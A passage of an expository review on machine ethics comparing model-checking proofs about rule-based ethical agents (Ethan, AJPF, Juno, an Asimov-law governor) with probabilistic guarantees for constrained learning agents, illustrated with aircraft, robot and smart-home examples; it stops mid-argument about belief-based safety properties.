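# Formal verification of symbolic ethical agents and statistical guarantees for constrained learners

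## What a guarantee about ethical behaviour can say

Machine ethics is the study of how computer systems can take ethical considerations into account when deciding what to do. Its practical side concerns machines that act without a person approving each step, such as unmanned aircraft, hospital robots and driverless cars. Anyone who certifies or buys such a machine will want some assurance that it follows the ethical rules its makers set. Researchers have developed two main ways to provide this assurance.

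Some researchers write the rules into the program as an explicit ranking and prove by logic that the program's choices always follow it. Others model the machine's situation with probabilities and rewards, compute or train a policy, and limit how often it may break a rule. Both groups speak of guarantees but mean different things by the word.

### Agents, models and the two meanings of "policy"

The rule-based approach usually starts from a BDI agent, a program that chooses plans using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the program's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its goals, and intentions are the plans it has committed to. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, give the example of a plan for eating. If the agent has the goal of eating and believes it has money but no food, it adopts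 the goal of going to the shop, buys food, adopts the goal of getting home, eats, and records the belief that it has eaten. In this technical sense, a belief is an entry in a data structure, which an engineer can read and a logical formula can refer to.

A BDI agent can also carry an ethical policy, which ranks concerns (things the agent should not bring about) by how bad it is to violate them. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, proposes a policy for an unmanned aircraft with four concerns, from worst to least bad: harming people, harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging other property. When the aircraft runs out of ordinary plans, a separate planner proposes new ones and annotates each with the concerns it risks violating. If the aircraft is low on fuel and must land either in a field with people in it or on an empty public road, it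 chooses the road, because damaging property ranks below harming people.

These researchers use model checking to establish that an agent obeys its ranking. In model checking, an algorithm tests whether a logical property holds in every possible run of a program or model. A run is one complete execution of the agent in its environment, which papers on reinforcement learning (training an agent by trial and reward) call an episode. Fisher and colleagues checked a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. They proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it also believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty.

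The other approach starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, write it as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, d⟩. S is a finite set of states and A is a finite set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R(s, a, s′) is the expected reward for that step, and d(s) is the probability of starting in s. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy, usually written π, gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action. For a car that has to merge from two lanes into one, the states could record the positions and speeds of the vehicles, and the policy would determine whether the car pulls in or holds back in each state. A constrained MDP adds a cost,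 such as one unit for each rule violation, and allows only policies that keep the expected total cost within a set limit.

"Policy" thus has two meanings in this literature. An ethical policy ranks wrongs but doesn't specify what to do in any particular situation. A policy in an MDP specifies how to act in every state. It doesn't rank wrongs, and the policy with the highest reward may be one that nobody would defend. Here "ethical policy" always means the ranking, and "policy" alone means the MDP kind.

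### An invented hospital robot

In this invented example, a robot delivers medicines in a hospital at night. It can take a corridor past sleeping patients, which earns 10 points for speed but wakes someone with probability 0.2, or a longer route, which earns 6 points and wakes no one. Each delivery is one run, and at most one patient wakes per run.

As an MDP, this problem is a single decision between two actions. For a BDI agent, the corridor plan carries the annotation "wakes a patient" and the longer route carries an empty annotation, so an agent whose only concern is the patients' sleep will take the longer route. The agent's comparison uses neither the points nor the figure 0.2. Dennis and colleagues state that they consider only whether a plan violates a concern, not to what degree. Their annotations also contain no probabilities, so the agent would treat a corridor that woke someone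 once in five hundred deliveries the same way.

An engineer might offer the hospital any of these four guarantees:

1. In every run the model allows, the robot wakes no one.
2. With probability at least 0.8, a run passes without a waking.
3. On average over many runs, the robot wakes at most 0.2 patients per run.
4. With 95% confidence, given the data from trial runs, the probability of a waking is at most 0.05.

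### Runs, chance and data

A guarantee that holds "in every run" is exhaustive. It covers all the runs in the model, and probabilities matter only for separating possible runs from impossible ones. A robot that always takes the longer route meets the guarantee, but one that ever takes the corridor does not, however rarely patients wake there. The proof rules out any waking, so if a robot with this guarantee wakes even one patient, either the model left out something that can happen, such as a squeaking wheel on the longer route, or the proof contains a mistake.

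Reinforcement learning has a similar guarantee. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes constraints that must hold "almost surely", which means with probability 1. In a model with finitely many states and runs of limited length, the two guarantees are equivalent because every possible run has a positive probability.

A probability guarantee gives the total probability of the runs in which nothing goes wrong, assuming the model's transition probabilities are correct. For the corridor this total is 0.8, so the robot could take the corridor every night and still satisfy the guarantee. We would then expect about twenty wakings in a hundred deliveries, so a single waking is no evidence against the guarantee, though forty in a hundred would be.

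An expectation guarantee uses the same probabilities but bounds an average. In the hospital example, the average number of wakings per run equals the probability of a waking, because no run contains more than one. Suppose instead that the corridor is quiet on 98 nights out of 100, and that on each of the other two the robot sets off an alarm that wakes ten patients. The average is still 0.2 wakings per run (0.02 × 10), but the probability of a quiet run rises from 0.8 to 0.98. A bound on the average therefore does not distinguish frequent small harms from rare large ones. A single night with ten patients awake does not refute the expectation guarantee either, since only a long record with too high an average would count against it.

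There is a link between the two, but it runs one way. Wachi and colleagues give the inequality

P(at least one violation) ≤ E(number of violations),

so a limit on the average also limits the probability of any violation. A limit on the probability, by contrast, leaves open how many violations a bad run contains. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, who train a humanoid robot and a small drone, make the same point when they call the two formulations "not equivalent". For a requirement such as avoiding collisions they regard a limit on the probability as the natural form.

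So far, the figure 0.2 has been part of the model. In practice, someone has to estimate such figures, and a confidence guarantee concerns how reliable the estimate is. Suppose engineers send the robot on 59 independent trial deliveries by the longer route, and no patient wakes. If the true probability of waking a patient were above 0.05, the probability of 59 quiet deliveries would be below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. A tester who announces that the probability of waking a patient is at most 0.05 only after 59 quiet trials will therefore make a false announcement in fewer than 5% of test series, whatever the true probability is.

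The 95% means that the method would give a correct bound for at least 95% of the test series the trials might have produced, not that tomorrow's delivery has a 95% chance of being quiet. One waking in later use is little evidence against the bound, which allows for wakings in up to one in twenty deliveries. Even a long record that put the true rate at 0.07 would not prove the method unsound, since the trials could have been one of the misleading series it allows for, or conditions could have changed since. A waking during the trials would change the bound itself, because the bound is calculated from the trial data. One in 59 deliveries would raise it from 0.05 to about 0.08.

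A confidence guarantee of this sort always contains another claim, about a probability or an average. The safety theorem of Mestres and colleagues is an example. Their algorithm revises a policy K times, and before each revision it uses N fresh runs to estimate where the current policy stands relative to its safety limit. If the starting policy is safe, then with probability at least 1 − Kδ every policy in the sequence stays within a stated margin of the limit. The limit may apply to an average or to the probability of a collision, while the term 1 − Kδ accounts for the chance that the sampled runs are misleading. This term shrinks with every revision. If δ is 0.0005, it is 95% after a hundred revisions and 90% after two hundred.

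None of the four kinds settles what should count as a violation. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a smart home they programmed with the principle of double effect, under which a bad consequence must not be the means to a good one. They assigned a value of −1 to lights being on, because lights consume resources. When a fire broke out in the dark, people needed the lights to see their way out. This made the lights a bad means to a good end, so the program would not evacuate the house. The program had followed its rules correctly, and a proof of this would have been sound but would not have helped the occupants.

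### Choice and outcome

A claim of any of the four kinds can concern the agent's choice, meaning which plan it selects given its beliefs, or the outcome, meaning what then happens in the world. Suppose the hospital robot believes that the rooms along the corridor are empty because its ward list is outdated. It takes the corridor and wakes a patient. The outcome is bad, but it is still true that the robot never picks a plan that it believes may wake someone. Conversely, a robot that believes patients are asleep there may take the corridor anyway. Four times out of five no one wakes, but even then the claim about its choices is false.

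Fisher and colleagues restrict their proofs to choices on purpose. They express the requirement as

B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ,

which reads: if the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ. The formula mentions beliefs and intentions and leaves out the actual effects of φ. They have a practical reason for this, namely that nobody can build a precise model of the real world, so nobody can say for certain what an action will bring about. They also appeal to the way people judge one another. We regard a person as behaving safely if they have considered the information they have and competently made the safest decision they think possible. The question of whether a system is correct then divides into whether it chooses correctly given its beliefs and how accurate those beliefs are, and the proofs address only its choices. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues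 (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, put the restriction into the result itself: the agent chooses, "to the best of its beliefs", the most ethical available plan.

This is valuable to a certifying authority because it separates a machine that does harm through a false belief from one that chooses a harmful plan despite its beliefs, though the difference matters little to the patient in the corridor.

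Claims about choices tend to come with exhaustive guarantees, because a BDI agent decides among discrete options that a model checker can check one by one. Claims about outcomes tend to come with probabilities. This pairing is only a habit of the two fields. For example, a policy that tosses a coin between the two routes supports a claim about the probability of a choice. The longer route supports an exhaustive claim about an outcome, but only because the example stipulates that no one ever wakes there.

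### What each side thinks of the other's guarantees

Dennis and Fisher doubt that anyone can currently verify learned ethics as firmly as programmed ethics. They contrast top-down systems, which apply an ethical theory that programmers have written out, with bottom-up systems, which learn ethical behaviour from data. Verification of top-down systems can draw on decades of work on symbolic programs. For purely bottom-up systems, they write, verification yields probabilistic results that depend on "quite strong (probabilistic) assumptions", and a full formal treatment may not yet be possible. They make an exception for hybrid systems that learn explicit rules, because existing methods can check those rules. In line with this view, *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends that symbolic components such as BDI agents make a system's executive decisions so that engineers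 can verify them. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still follows that advice. It notes that the model checker examines the code the agent will run, and does so beforehand, without affecting the agent's performance.

Researchers in planning and learning reply that chance is part of the problem, so a model has to include it. Nashed and colleagues grant that logic-based systems are easy to interpret and open to theoretical guarantees. They object that nuanced behaviour becomes harder to specify as agents grow more capable, and that nobody has yet solved the difficulties of using these systems where one action can have several results. They cite *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016), which argues more broadly that a symbolic agent cannot reason about conditions nobody encoded,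 so it cannot learn what is ethical or decide while it is unsure. Mestres and colleagues assume less knowledge than a planner has, because the transition function in their MDP is unknown. In the hospital example, the robot would not be given the 0.2 and would have to learn it from its own deliveries.

Researchers on this side disagree among themselves. Nashed and colleagues hold that earlier systems that mix task reward with reward for ethical conduct cannot produce any guarantees, and they impose the ethical requirement as a separate constraint on the policy.

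Critics of the symbolic approach have a point about uncertainty, and its practitioners concede it. Fisher and colleagues put uncertainty and probability first among their tasks for future work. They would like to verify that an agent never chooses an action it believes is more likely to end badly than its other options. Some later work in machine ethics models chance from the outset. The planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), for example, works on an MDP and weighs several moral theories. The test case is whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

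The learning results also rest on strong assumptions. The theorem of Mestres and colleagues requires, among other things, known bounds on the bias of the estimates and a solvable optimisation problem at every revision, and they acknowledge that their experiments on real robots do not meet some of its assumptions. The proof about a BDI agent also has assumptions, which are easier to overlook because they contain no numbers. For example, it assumes that the planner's annotation lists every concern that a plan puts at risk.

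## How model checking verifies a rule-based agent's ethical choices

The unmanned aircraft with four ranked concerns is programmed in Ethan, an agent language that Dennis and colleagues built in 2013 by extending the BDI language Gwendolen. They used a model checker to show that an Ethan agent accepts a violation only when its other plans are at least as bad. The proof covers only the choice between plans, not the steps that come before it.

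### From failed plans to a ranking

In ordinary BDI languages, ethics plays no part in the choice between plans. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) describes the usual scheme for one of them, AgentSpeak, in which each plan belongs to a goal and has a guard, usually a condition on the agent's beliefs. The agent considers a plan only while it holds the goal and adopts it only if the guard is true. If several plans qualify, AgentSpeak selects one.

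Dennis and colleagues assume that the programmer's own plans in Ethan are ethical by default and that someone has already verified them against the Rules of the Air, which pilots must follow. Ethan uses the ethical policy when no plan fits the situation, or when the agent has tried a fitting plan without success. To recognise the second case, Ethan records each plan it uses for the current goal and doesn't use it for that goal again.

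When Ethan runs out of plans, it sends the external planner the goal and a list of the concerns that apply in the current phase of flight, then ranks the annotated plans it receives. Dennis and colleagues considered letting the planner rank the plans too, but preferred not to reveal the aircraft's ethical policy to it. Keeping the ranking inside the agent program also lets a model checker examine it. They wrote the list of plans for each scenario by hand rather than building a general planner.

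The concerns must be specific to the phase of flight, because moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. The designers therefore write entries of the form E(c, φ, i), where c is the phase, φ is an observable outcome that counts as a violation in that phase, and i is its rank. A higher rank means a worse violation.

Ethan first compares two plans by the worst concern each one violates, and the plan whose worst violation has the lower rank is more ethical. If those ranks are the same, Ethan counts each plan's violations rank by rank, from the worst down, and prefers the plan with fewer violations at the first rank where the counts differ. Plans with the same counts at every rank are equally ethical.

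In the low-fuel scenario, the aircraft cannot find a safe landing site and the planner offers three others:

| Landing site | Concerns at risk | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure; objects on the ground; 500-feet low-flying rule; own aircraft | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Field with people | People; 500-feet low-flying rule | 5, 2 |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure; 500-feet low-flying rule | 4, 2 |

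The field with people comes last because only that plan has a rank 5 violation. The other two sites tie at rank 4, but only landing among the power lines also risks a rank 3 violation, so the agent chooses the road.

Adding up the ranks would give a different ordering. The totals are 10 for the power lines, 7 for the people and 6 for the road, so if the road were blocked, an agent that minimised the total would land among the people. Ethan would choose the power lines, because under its plan order no number of lesser violations can outweigh a single graver one. This is attractive when the graver concern is human life, but the same rule also governs the choice between damage to infrastructure and damage to the aircraft.

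### How AJPF runs the program through every branch

In much of model checking, engineers write and check a separate model of a system, so the result depends on how well the model matches the software. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes an alternative in which the checker tests a property on all executions of the program itself. This is possible in Java because a modified virtual machine (the software that executes Java programs) can follow one path through a program, back up and follow another. Java Pathfinder does this for Java programs in general. Agent Java Pathfinder (AJPF) adapts it to agents by running the agent program in an interpreter written in Java, which in turn runs on Pathfinder's virtual machine.

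*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) compares model checking to exhaustive testing. The agent runs until it needs outside information. The model checker, AJPF, then supplies one possible input, and the agent continues. When the run ends or reaches a state AJPF has already examined, AJPF returns to the last point where the input could have been different and supplies another. It repeats this until no untried inputs remain, checking the property along the way. If the property fails, AJPF can return the run that violated it as a counterexample.

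Dennis and colleagues applied this method to an Ethan agent that meets an erratic intruder. Another aircraft approaches head-on, and the Rules of the Air require a turn to the right. The agent turns right but the intruder keeps coming. The agent has no ordinary plans left, so it calls the planner, which offers three:

- turn left, which breaks the rule about turning right (rank 2);
- make an emergency landing, which risks breaking the 500-feet rule (rank 2), hitting objects on the ground (rank 3) and hitting another aircraft (rank 4);
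- return to base, which risks hitting another aircraft (rank 4).

The agent turns left first. If the intruder matches this turn as well, the agent returns to base.

For the verification, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so any of the three plans might succeed or fail. AJPF explored every order in which the agent could attempt them. Checking each property involved 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer with 4 GB of memory.

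### The property and its gaps

The researchers proved four formulas, one for each concern. The formula for hitting objects on the ground (φ₃) is

□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄])),

where φ₄ is hitting another aircraft. The symbol □ means "always" and B means "the agent believes". The term concern(φ₃) means that the selected plan violates φ₃, and others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]) means that every untried plan violates φ₃, φ₄ or both. In words, whenever the agent believes that its selected plan risks hitting something on the ground, it also believes that every untried plan risks this or a collision with an aircraft. The other formulas have the same shape. Together they establish that if the chosen plan violates a concern, every untried plan violates one at least as grave.

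The four formulas require less than the plan order does. Suppose that turning left has failed and a faulty agent makes an emergency landing instead of returning to base. This breaks the plan order, because landing risks violations at ranks 2, 3 and 4, while returning to base risks only the one at rank 4. All four formulas still hold, because returning to base violates φ₄, the most serious concern, which appears in every list. The formulas therefore detect an agent that ignores a plan whose worst violation is less serious, but not one that adds unnecessary lesser violations. Dennis and colleagues note that further formulas of a similar kind can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option.

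AJPF's property language could refer to an agent's beliefs but had no terms for ethics, so the researchers made Ethan store its annotations and untried plans as beliefs. They describe this as undesirable because adding beliefs only for verification could change the program's behavior.

The ranks can introduce a different kind of error. In another scenario from the same paper, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. It can turn left and hit the runway lights, turn right and perhaps hit a member of staff, or continue towards a manned aircraft that is crossing the runway. In the text, damaging the agent's own aircraft has rank 1 and hitting the manned one has rank 4, and the agent turns left. The printed code reverses these numbers, so an agent that applied the plan order to them would continue straight towards the manned aircraft.

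The reversal may be only a slip in the printed listing, but it matters for how engineers should write properties. A formula that lists the concerns in their intended order would fail on the reversed agent and expose the mistake, while one generated from the agent's own numbers would hold because the agent follows the ranking it has.

Dennis and Fisher also distinguish two sorts of property. Some establish that the program implements its ethical theory correctly, while others use specific scenarios to establish that the designers identified the right rules. In one such scenario, an emergency landing, AJPF checked every combination of available sites, including an empty field, where landing violates no rules. The aircraft landed on the public road only when no empty field was available. A reversed ranking has a good chance of failing a test like this, because a person has decided in advance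 which site is right.

The landing check used the short list of four concerns, from harming people down to damaging property. The road and the field with power lines have the same annotation on this list, so the plan order cannot rank one above the other the way it did with the longer list.

### Every possible annotation

In the intruder scenario, the three plans and their annotations were fixed. A certifier would want to know whether the agent also chooses correctly among plans nobody has written down yet. To find out, researchers check the decision component alone, replacing the planner and the rest of the world with a test environment that supplies every annotation the component could receive.

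Dennis, Fisher and Winfield applied model checking to a consequence engine, a component that intercepts a robot's choice of action. The engine simulates each available action, scores the predicted outcomes by severity and passes on only the most ethical actions. It selects the actions with the lowest total severity for humans and uses the total for the robot only to break ties.

The test environment offered four abstract actions. For each one, the simulation could report any combination of four outcomes: a human falls into a hole, the robot falls into the hole, a human collides with something, or the robot does. This gives 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four. AJPF explored all of them and confirmed that the engine selects an action it predicts will put a human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. It selects an action it predicts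 will put the robot in the hole only if it predicts that each alternative will put the robot or a human there, or cause a human to collide with something.

These proofs, like others about choices, hold even if the simulator's predictions are wrong. The researchers separately examined what actually happens to the humans, using a small grid world.

Dennis and colleagues list the engine's limits. Because humans always come first, a robot could not move slightly too close to a person even to avoid being destroyed. The engine evaluates an outcome the same way whatever the circumstances. It also simulates only one action at a time, so it may make a blameless choice that leaves only unethical options. A proof about each separate choice would not reveal this problem.

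The checked program also differed from the one on the original robots, which Winfield and other colleagues had built earlier. The original program was written in Python and selected actions by a weighted sum of scores. AJPF needs Java, so the researchers wrote a new version with a stricter order of priorities, and the proof applies to that version.

### A governor on real robots

Bremner and colleagues tried to narrow this gap with a governor, a layer that reviews what a robot's ordinary controller proposes. The governor ranks tasks by Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. A robot must not injure a human or allow one to come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless doing so conflicts with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the other two. The researchers chose these laws only because they are simple and familiar, and they acknowledge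 the laws' well-known shortcomings.

A task in this system is a place for the robot to go. The governor simulates each task that the controller proposes. If all of them leave the human too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could intercept the human. A BDI program then compares the tasks in pairs, first by how far the human ends up from danger, then by how far the robot ends up from its assigned destination, and last by the robot's own distance from danger. Two further rules break ties. When the human is close to danger, the program favors the shorter walk, because the robot may fall on the way. Otherwise it favors the plan that gives the robot more time to wait at the interception point.

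Each of the three main comparisons has a threshold. If two tasks both leave the human far enough from danger, they count as equal under the first law and the second law decides. The thresholds are therefore part of the robot's ethics. Bremner and colleagues point out that a high threshold for the robot's own danger could make it more likely to protect itself.

Researchers tested the governor in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with two small NAO humanoid robots, one carrying the governor and the other standing in for a human. The arena held two objects, one designated as dangerous. When the "human" stood still, the governed robot avoided the dangerous object if its own controller had set that object as the goal, but went there if the human commanded it. In the rescue trials, the human walked towards the dangerous object at about 2 centimetres per second. The robot, which was twice as fast, moved to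 intercept, and the human stopped. If the human had ordered the robot to the dangerous object, the robot carried out the rescue first and obeyed afterwards.

Bremner and colleagues report a single trial for each setting, which they describe as representative of several. The trials show the governor working on physical robots but give no success rate. In the rescues without the tie-breaking rules, the governor's predictions of travel times were inaccurate and the robot approached the human from the side. It succeeded because it replanned about once a second.

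Software translated the agent's Python rules into a Java structure that AJPF could run. The translation works only if programmers follow certain restrictions, such as using no loops or branches in the body of a rule. Because AJPF checks a model extracted from the Python code rather than the code itself, the researchers recommend a checker that works on Python directly for full assurance.

For each pair of tasks and each law, the test environment could return that the first task was better, the second was better, or neither was, without giving any distances. The researchers proved one property for each law. For the third law, for example, they proved that if the robot selects a task that puts it in more danger than another task would, the other task must be worse under the first or second law.

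With two tasks, the model had 1,192 states and each property took between 43 and 52 seconds to check. With three tasks, the researchers stopped the checker after a week. Much of the difference comes from the growth in possible combinations of results. Three laws with three possible results each give 27 combinations for one pair of tasks. Three tasks form three pairs, which gives 27³ = 19,683 combinations before the tie-breaking rules add more.

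Many of these combinations could never arise. The environment might supply comparisons in which task 1 is better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1, although no real set of distances from danger could produce this cycle. In such cases no task is best, so the program selects nothing. Each of the three properties about Asimov's laws begins "if the robot selects this task", so an agent that never selected anything would satisfy all three. Bremner and colleagues therefore also tested whether the agent eventually selects some task, and AJPF quickly found a counterexample.

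In response, the researchers restricted the environment to consistent comparisons, so if task 1 is better than task 2 and task 2 is better than task 3, task 1 must be better than task 3. This leaves 19 of the 27 possible sets of results for three tasks under one law, and reduces the total for three laws from 19,683 to 6,859. A similar assumption about the overall ranking removed further cases. The checks for the three properties now finished, each covering 1,708,076 states and taking between 64 and 76 hours. The agent also passed a check that it eventually selects a task, which took about three days.

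The restricted proof needs a mild assumption that the first proof did not, and Bremner and colleagues argue informally that their comparisons satisfy it. A more practical doubt is whether checking three tasks is enough. Bremner and colleagues consider three sufficient because the planner adds three interception points, but in the rescue trials the program chose among five tasks (the three interception points and the two objects). The proof does not cover five tasks, which form ten pairs instead of three, though a program that compares tasks two at a time probably behaves the same way with five.

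### Rules that change with the context

Ethan's ranking depends on the phase of flight, and the aircraft can be in only one phase at a time. Dennis and colleagues recognised that overlapping contexts would cause a problem. If one context ranks φ₂ above φ₁ and another ranks φ₃ above φ₁, the agent cannot compare φ₂ with φ₃.

*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) presents Juno, an agent that can be in several contexts at once. Juno contains an existing ethical reasoner, HERA, which can apply different moral theories. The values and goals HERA needs form its ethical encoding. Each context has a guard formula, such as "night", and a list of changes to the encoding that apply when the guard is true.

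On each cycle, Juno updates its beliefs from what it perceives and determines which guards are true. It then returns to a default encoding and applies the changes for every current context. HERA identifies the permissible actions, and Juno selects and executes one. The designers must ensure that contexts that can hold at the same time never assign different values to the same item, because the result would then depend on the order of the updates.

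One example in the paper is a smart home that decides whether to switch off the lights. Having the lights off is worth 1 because it saves electricity. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and in the evening, but 0 at night, when people are asleep. In the evening, switching off the lights would score 1 − 10 = −9, so they stay on. At night it scores 1, so they go off. They also go off during the day, because people can see without them.

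Juno's choice also depends on its moral theory. Suppose children are being noisy while a parent wants to watch television, and a games console would keep them quiet. A utilitarian Juno, which adds up the value of the consequences, switches the console on. A Kantian Juno, which may not use a person merely as a means to an end, refuses because the children gain nothing from the parent watching television. It allows the console if the parent wants to wrap Christmas presents, because the children benefit from those. The Kantian reasoner can only veto actions, so the researchers let the utilitarian one choose among those that remain.

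To verify Juno, AJPF varies which guards are true from one cycle to the next and explores every sequence of contexts. The researchers proved

□(B(fire) ⇒ ◇D(evacuate)),

where ◇ means "eventually" and D(evacuate) means that the agent has attempted to evacuate the house. Both the utilitarian and the Kantian agent satisfied this property, unlike the version based on double effect that would not evacuate. The formula requires the agent to respond to a fire in any context but sets no deadline, so an evacuation an hour later would also satisfy it.

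Model checking is particularly useful if the owners of a house can edit its values, as Dennis and colleagues expect they may want to. Parents who change their minds about screen time could safely test that edit by trial and error, but it would be dangerous to rely on trial and error to reveal that an edit had disabled the response to a fire. A counterexample from the model checker would identify the situation in which the edit goes wrong.

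### What limits scale, and the alternatives

The verified examples are small because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of plans. In the consequence engine's test environment, a fifth action would multiply the 65,536 combinations by 16, to just over a million. A fifth possible outcome for each of the four actions would have the same effect.

AJPF also explores states slowly. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), a paper on verifying programs in another agent language, describes it as particularly slow and notes that it explores the whole state space again for each property. In the fastest of the three-task runs on Asimov's laws, AJPF examined about seven states per second. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* still relies on it for Gwendolen agents, and suggests translating the verified formulas into natural language so that people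 without formal training can check them against the requirements.

Giving the state space to a faster checker can save time. Researchers have written translations from AJPF to SPIN, a general-purpose model checker, and to PRISM, which also computes probabilities. An earlier method converted programs in a variant of AgentSpeak directly into SPIN's input language, but the vGOAL paper lists the obscurity of that conversion among the method's main limitations.

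MCMAS is a model checker for systems with several agents. According to *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024), its input is a file that fully describes the agents and their environment. *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) applies it to teams of people and drones that search a disaster area, with 11 agents in the largest model. The dilemmas are harsher than those in Ethan. In one, a drone about to lose power above a football stadium must either crash into the crowd or climb and hit a small passenger aircraft. Engineers can use the counterexamples and a step-by-step simulation to see why the model allows one action and rules out another. The proof covers only the description in the file, so it applies to real drones only if their software behaves as described. AJPF avoids this problem for Gwendolen agents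 by running the agent program itself.

With a proof assistant, the user constructs a mathematical proof and the software checks each step, so nothing has to enumerate the states. *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) examines this approach for systems with several agents. In principle, a single proof could establish that a program picks the best plan from a list of any length, which would remove the three-task limit on Asimov's governor. But constructing the proof takes human labour. Bremner and colleagues note that many other verification techniques require someone to rewrite the program by hand in a modelling language and may need a person to guide the proof. With their own tools, a programmer supplies the Python rules and a list of possible inputs, and AJPF carries out the verification, provided that there are few enough combinations for it to finish.

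## From verified choices to outcomes in the world

A faster checker or a proof assistant would let engineers verify an agent that chooses among more plans, but the result would still cover only what the agent chooses given its beliefs. The proof takes the ethical policy, the agent's beliefs and the annotations as given. Good choices can be expected to lead to good outcomes only if the policy ranks the concerns as people would want, the beliefs are true, and the annotations list the concerns that each plan puts at risk.

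### An ethical policy with an unintended result

Ideally, an engineer would prove that a machine always does the right thing, but Dennis and Fisher point out that people often disagree about what that is. In the best-known trolley problem, for example, people disagree about whether to divert a runaway trolley towards one person to stop it killing five. One response is to ask the people affected which values matter most to them, write the answers into the program and have those people sign off on the result. Dennis and Fisher offer their smart home that would not evacuate as a counterexample to the view that such a system is correct by construction and needs no further verification.

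In a simplified version of its Juno model, the home can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. Four causal rules determine what follows:

- The lights are on if the home turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daytime.
- People leave if the home attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave or if there is no danger in the house.

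The model assigns a utility of −1 to the lights being on and 10 to people being safe. It also records what each action is intended to achieve. Evacuation is intended to make people leave, and turning on the lights is intended to have the lights on.

The home's version of the doctrine of double effect permits an option only under five conditions:

1. The action itself does not have negative utility.
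2. No intended consequence has negative utility.
3. At least one intended consequence has positive utility.
4. No negative consequence is a means to a positive one.
5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

The program tests whether one consequence is a means to another by removing the first from the model and recalculating. If the lights were off during a fire at night, people could not see, would not leave and would not be safe. The lights are therefore a means to safety. Their utility is negative.

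With these numbers, and zero for everything else, the four options at night come out as follows:

| Option | Result | Total utility | Why the rules forbid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do neither | People stay in danger | 0 | Total is not above zero |
| Lights only | People can see, but there is no evacuation | −1 | Total is negative |
| Evacuation only | People cannot see and do not leave | 0 | Total is not above zero |
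| Both | People get out | 9 | The lights are a negative means to safety |

None of the four is permissible, so the home does not evacuate. An agent that added up utilities would have chosen to do both. The conflict over the lights disappears in daylight, when people can see without them, so a designer who tested only a daytime fire would not have noticed it.

Dennis and Fisher admit that they did not fully understand the doctrine's conditions when they wrote the model, and they expect that many others would have missed the problem too. The team that built Juno could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The −1 would then belong to the electricity use, which helps nobody escape, and the total for doing both would still be 9. The same change would resolve a second conflict in the printed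 model, where the home intends the lights to be on even though this has negative utility.

The two versions of the model have the same fire, lights and electricity bill, and differ only in which entry carries the −1. One version results in the family being left in a burning house, but people who would approve either version would probably approve both.

### What scenarios can catch

Dennis and Fisher compare their two sorts of property, correct implementation and correct rules, to what engineers call verification and validation. Verification establishes that a system meets its specification, and validation establishes that it is the system people wanted. The smart home would pass verification but fail validation. Dennis and Fisher describe their proofs about the governor with Asimov's laws as verification only. The proofs established that the program kept to the chosen preferences, but did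 not establish that those preferences matched anyone's values.

That the home must respond to every fire is a validation requirement. A model checker can test it against every combination of background conditions in the model, which is useful here because neither fire nor darkness alone causes the failure. Scenarios can also expose an incorrectly entered ranking, such as the reversed one in Dennis and colleagues' brake-failure code.

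This method needs someone who knows the right answer in advance, which is easy for a house fire but impossible for the trolley problem while people disagree about it. It also covers only the kinds of situation that somebody has thought of, so a home that passes every test about fires may still fail in a flood. Dennis and Fisher suggest that if a home learns its owners' values over time and stores them as explicit rules, it could recheck itself against standard scenarios and flag preferences that seem to go against ordinary ethics.

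### Beliefs

A conventional safety property has the form □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) replaces it with □B¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. A model checker can test this second property without a model of the physical world.

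To get from the second formula back to the first, an engineer needs another premise:

□(B¬bad → ¬bad).

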